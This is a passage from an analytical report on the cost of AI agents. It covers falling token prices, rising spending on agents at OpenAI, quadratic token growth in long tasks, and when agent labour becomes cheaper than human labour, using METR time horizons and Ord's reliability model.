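Denain also doubts the 10,000-fold estimate. The charts have few points and no numbers on the horizontal axis, and OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of training costs. In one study of smaller training runs, a better RL method had more than twice the slope of a standard one on comparable benchmarks. If a similar improvement applied to o1, RL training would have been about as effective as longer reasoning.

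Much of the dispute depends on which customer is paying. A customer who needs the same task done every year pays a high price only at first. Ord is right that the burden persists for a customer who always moves to the hardest task that models can do, because that customer keeps paying launch prices.

Denain isn't certain that the rapid fall in cost will continue. Models below some minimum size may be unable to work as good general agents, however well they are distilled. Heavily distilled models also seem more brittle and do unusually well on benchmarks, so the tests may partly exaggerate the fall. These doubts matter most for long jobs. In Denain's example, an AI system first becomes able to copy the web interface of a complex economic model at a cost of $50,000. If the cost fell 10× a year, the job would cost $500 after two years. At the 2× a year that Erol and colleagues' data imply for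 customer-service tasks, it would still cost $12,500.

### Why total spending grows

A customer's bill is the number of tasks times the tokens per task times the price per token. If the price per token falls tenfold and token use grows fiftyfold, spending rises fivefold. The economist William Stanley Jevons described the same effect in 1865, when more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

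OpenAI's staff are an extreme case. The company's September report, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), values the median researcher's use of coding agents at more than $600 a day in mid-August, at the prices outside customers pay. Tunguz (2026) reads the report's chart as showing $14 a day in late March. OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), puts the median at $2,400 a day, a further fourfold rise in about two months. This agrees with Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*.

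These figures are list prices. At OpenAI's reported compute margin of 70%, $2,400 of use costs the company around $720. The heaviest users are far above the median. A tenth of the research staff used more than $7,000 a day in August. Tunguz converts this to $2.5 million a year, assuming they work every day, but over 250 working days it would be $1.75 million.

This growth probably came from agents becoming good enough for people to hand them much more work. Cheaper tokens can't explain it, because Zhu's index of list prices showed no clear movement between January and July 2026, while the median researcher's use was already rising steeply. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) studied users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and the share of individual users who made at least one request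 that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold.

People also run several agents at once. More than a tenth of Codex users manage three or more simultaneously at some point each week, according to Johnston and colleagues. In OpenAI's research organization, agents worked a total of 3.1 eight-hour days in August for every day a person worked. Use has grown among people who aren't programmers too. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that median token use rose 56-fold in research, 32-fold in customer support and 13-fold in the legal department between November 2025 and June 2026.

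Longer jobs also use disproportionately more tokens, because the earlier steps count as input again at each new one. If each step adds k tokens, a job of n steps uses

input tokens = k × n × (n + 1) / 2

If each step of an agent's job adds 2,000 tokens and the model processes all the earlier text again, ten steps use 110,000 input tokens and 100 steps use 10.1 million. That is about 92 times as many tokens for ten times as many steps. Even with a 90% discount on stored text from earlier steps, the input for the longer job costs about 41 times as much. Agents can limit this growth by summarizing or discarding old steps.

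The models may also have grown. Nesov (2026), in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, guesses that the largest reached 10 to 20 trillion parameters by September 2026, about ten times the practical limit a year earlier. Growth on that scale would help explain why the newest models' tokens are expensive.

OpenAI's employees don't pay for their tokens, and the company has strategic reasons to encourage heavy use, so its figures are a poor guide to what other firms will spend. Some firms have started to economize. ITPro reports that Microsoft has joined a growing list of companies discouraging "tokenmaxxing", or using as many tokens as possible.

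### When does AI work become cheaper than human work?

Many forecasts of automation extrapolate the length of task that AI agents can do. METR, a research organization that tests agents, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. A model may reach a given horizon before it is worth using, however. If a task first costs C with AI and H with a person, and the AI cost falls by a factor of F a year, the delay before AI becomes cheaper is

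delay in years = ln(C / H) / ln F

If a job costs $50,000 with AI and $5,000 with a person, AI would take one year to match the person's cost if its price fell 10× a year, 1.4 years at 5× and 3.3 years at 2×.

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord argues that such delays may be getting longer. Ord took a METR chart of time horizons at different budgets and divided each budget by the horizon it bought. The result is an hourly cost to compare with a software engineer's $120:

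| Model | Hourly cost on shorter tasks | Hourly cost near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (two-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this moderate evidence and warns that METR estimated the costs of OpenAI's models from o1's prices, so those estimates could be several times too high.

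METR's records of individual tasks conflict with Ord's calculation. When a model completed a task near its time horizon, the cost was typically about 3% of the human cost, with no upward trend from older to newer models. The two differ mainly because a model's horizon depends partly on its successes at much longer tasks. The budget in Ord's calculation has to cover those expensive tasks, but Ord divides it by the shorter horizon. For example, GPT-5 completed tasks of one to two hours at a median cost of $1.29, whereas Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10.

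The 3% figure is probably too low for a typical job, because it counts only successes, and models may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks. But most models still cost less than humans when failures were included, so the data are better evidence than Ord's chart that agents are affordable at their current limits.

The rising cost of using the best models doesn't necessarily make AI less competitive with human labour. If time horizons double every three months, the longest feasible task grows 16-fold in a year, so its cost could also grow 16-fold without rising relative to the cost of human labour. This doesn't apply to GPQA Diamond, where the questions stay the same and a more expensive record score means paying more for each answer.

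Reliability can matter more than price. *Agent economics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a simple model, also due to Ord, in which an agent has the same chance of failing in each hour of a task. An agent that succeeds at half of one-hour tasks then succeeds at a quarter of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. If each attempt costs 3% of what a person would charge, and the customer retries until one works, the expected costs are:

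| Length of task | Chance of success | Average attempts needed | Cost compared with a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 50% | 2 | 6% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 4 | 12% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 16 | 48% |
| 6 hours | 1.6% | 64 | 192% |

AI is cheaper for tasks of up to about five hours. A tenfold price cut would extend that to about 8.4 hours, but doubling how long an agent is reliable would extend it to about ten hours at the same price. On these assumptions, getting the time horizon wrong by a factor of two would make a forecast less accurate than getting the price wrong by a factor of ten.

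Like the cost-of-pass formula, this calculation leaves out the cost of checking answers. If checking each attempt takes a person a tenth of the time needed to do the task by hand, checking all 16 attempts at a four-hour task takes 1.6 times as much human labour as doing it by hand. Customers can avoid much of this checking by correcting an agent as it works instead of starting again, and OpenAI's researchers often do. According to the company's September report, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully. Cheaper tokens don't reduce the cost of the time people spend checking and correcting the AI's work.
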